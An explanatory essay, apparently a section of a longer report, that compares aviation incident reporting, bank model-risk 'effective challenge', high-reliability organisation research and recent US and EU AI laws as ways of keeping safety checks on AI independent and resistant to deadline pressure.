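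In 1976 the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes the reporters' names before sharing the reports. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA.

A voluntary system for reporting near misses can work even if most people stay silent. If people report only one near miss in ten, there is a 96% chance that a fault will have been reported at least once by the time it has caused 30 near misses. But voluntary reports are a poor guide to how common a fault is, because a rise may mean only that people are reporting more often.

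The NTSB, which investigated Uber's fatal crash, is independent of the FAA and the airlines, publishes its findings, and decides for itself what period to investigate. By contrast, OpenAI chose the seven days that outside researchers examined after the Hugging Face break-in.

The reporting system and the NTSB can't ground an aircraft themselves, but they supply evidence to the FAA, which can, and publishing that evidence makes it harder to ignore. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft and training have also improved, so it is difficult to say how much of the gain came from reporting and investigation.

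Barkett and colleagues recommend both for AI. An operator could start by letting reviewers admit, without penalty, that they approved output they had not read. Approval logs do not record this, and reviewers have no reason to volunteer it if they expect punishment.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have long used statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they might lose. US regulators ask them to subject these models to *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) said that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. It said the people who validated a model should generally not develop it, use it or have a stake in whether it passed. It also called for each model to be reviewed at least once a year, including in good times, when estimates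 of risk "can become overly optimistic".

Bank regulators replaced their earlier guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for challengers with the expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes, but it gives more weight to how rigorous a review is than to how the bank is organised. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the new guidance drops the earlier detail on separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

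The new guidance also allows for urgency. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it, but "an urgent business need" may lead them to use it sooner. In that case, the guidance recommends informing the relevant people of the model's limitations and considering controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

This is reasonable because a bank that must act quickly can reduce L by using the model on fewer or smaller loans. However, the guidance sets no deadline for validation and does not specify who decides that a need is urgent. If the department that wants the model decides, the people responsible for delivering on time can grant themselves the exception.

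The current guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It calls for effective challenge of a conventional credit-scoring model but not of an AI agent that drafts lending decisions. Banks must work out their own controls for these excluded systems. KPMG (2026) reported in April that regulators planned to request information about them.

Effective challenge meets the opening test well on paper, particularly in the 2011 version. Outsiders can rarely see how it works in practice, because banks keep their validation reports confidential.

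### Can an organisation stay careful for decades?

Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether any structure can keep a dangerous system safe indefinitely. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them, because their parts interact unpredictably and one failure leads to another too quickly for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for instance, a valve stuck open and contradictory instruments misled the operators. Barkett and colleagues add that the plant's staff had grown used to handling small faults with informal workarounds.

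A group at Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described US aircraft carriers, where aircraft take off and land within seconds of one another. Even the most junior sailor on deck must halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior, and officers do not punish a sailor whose alarm turns out to be false. These practices make carriers about as good an example as we have of an institution that can hold a standard against pressure.

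The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. No American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group. But he found a series of near misses, including some that safety measures had contributed to. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland near the early-warning radar station it had been monitoring. The crew was watching the station so that commanders could tell an attack from a communications failure. If the bomber had hit the station and caused a nuclear explosion, commanders might have thought an attack had begun. Sagan also found that military organisations often played down such events to protect their reputations.

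Neither side's evidence is conclusive. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and may have overlooked others that had the same habits and still suffered disasters. Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because a system that has run safely for 50 years could still fail. Aircraft carriers have advantages that most firms lack, including constant training, large crews and no competitor trying to release a product first.

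Perrow's account suggests that operators of AI tools should slow work down where an error could spread. An AI agent that changes live systems can cause a chain of failures within minutes. If its changes wait an hour before taking effect, a person has time to stop them. Every change takes longer, but the safeguard does not depend on anyone being brave enough to challenge a manager.

### What AI law requires

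As of December 2026, most of the relevant AI laws rely on developers and operators to check themselves. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) summarise the main American laws, which apply to developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | The developer |
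| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual audits | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act's rules on human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Put a competent person in a position to overrule or stop a high-risk system | The operator's own staff |

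Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Outsiders can then compare the current rules with the original ones, as anyone could have done with NASA's limits on O-ring damage. But the developer chooses the rules and can weaken them if it gives a reason. The law's whistleblower protections may help more when a deadline is close, because they give employees a way around a manager who is determined to release the model.

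The fines are small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest of them. If a week's delay would cost such a company $10 million, the fine alone will not make it wait, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

Illinois's audits come closest to an independent check, since auditors have no product to release. But a developer that releases a model every month could release 12 between annual audits. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors may also be reluctant to risk losing a client. For this reason, Barkett and colleagues recommend funding outside evaluators from sources other than the developers.

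The EU AI Act is more specific about who can stop the work. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The developer must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

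But the Act does not require these people to be independent of whoever wants the result. The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim also had the authority to overrule the system. Such authority does little good if people are too busy to use it or if using it harms their careers.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July also postponed the oversight duties, most of which the EU had planned to apply from August 2026. Systems for listed uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products that other EU safety laws cover has until 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

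A separate part of the Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission is not responsible for any company's launch date, so on paper this is the strongest power in any of these laws. But it is designed for serious risks in the models themselves, and will not help a reviewer who has to approve 200 outputs by Friday.

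California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the other duties in the table have not begun to apply, so it is too early to know whether any of these laws keeps standards in place. SB 53 may produce the first useful evidence, because once developers have published enough changes to their frameworks, researchers can use the dates of those changes to test for drift in the way Barkett and colleagues proposed.
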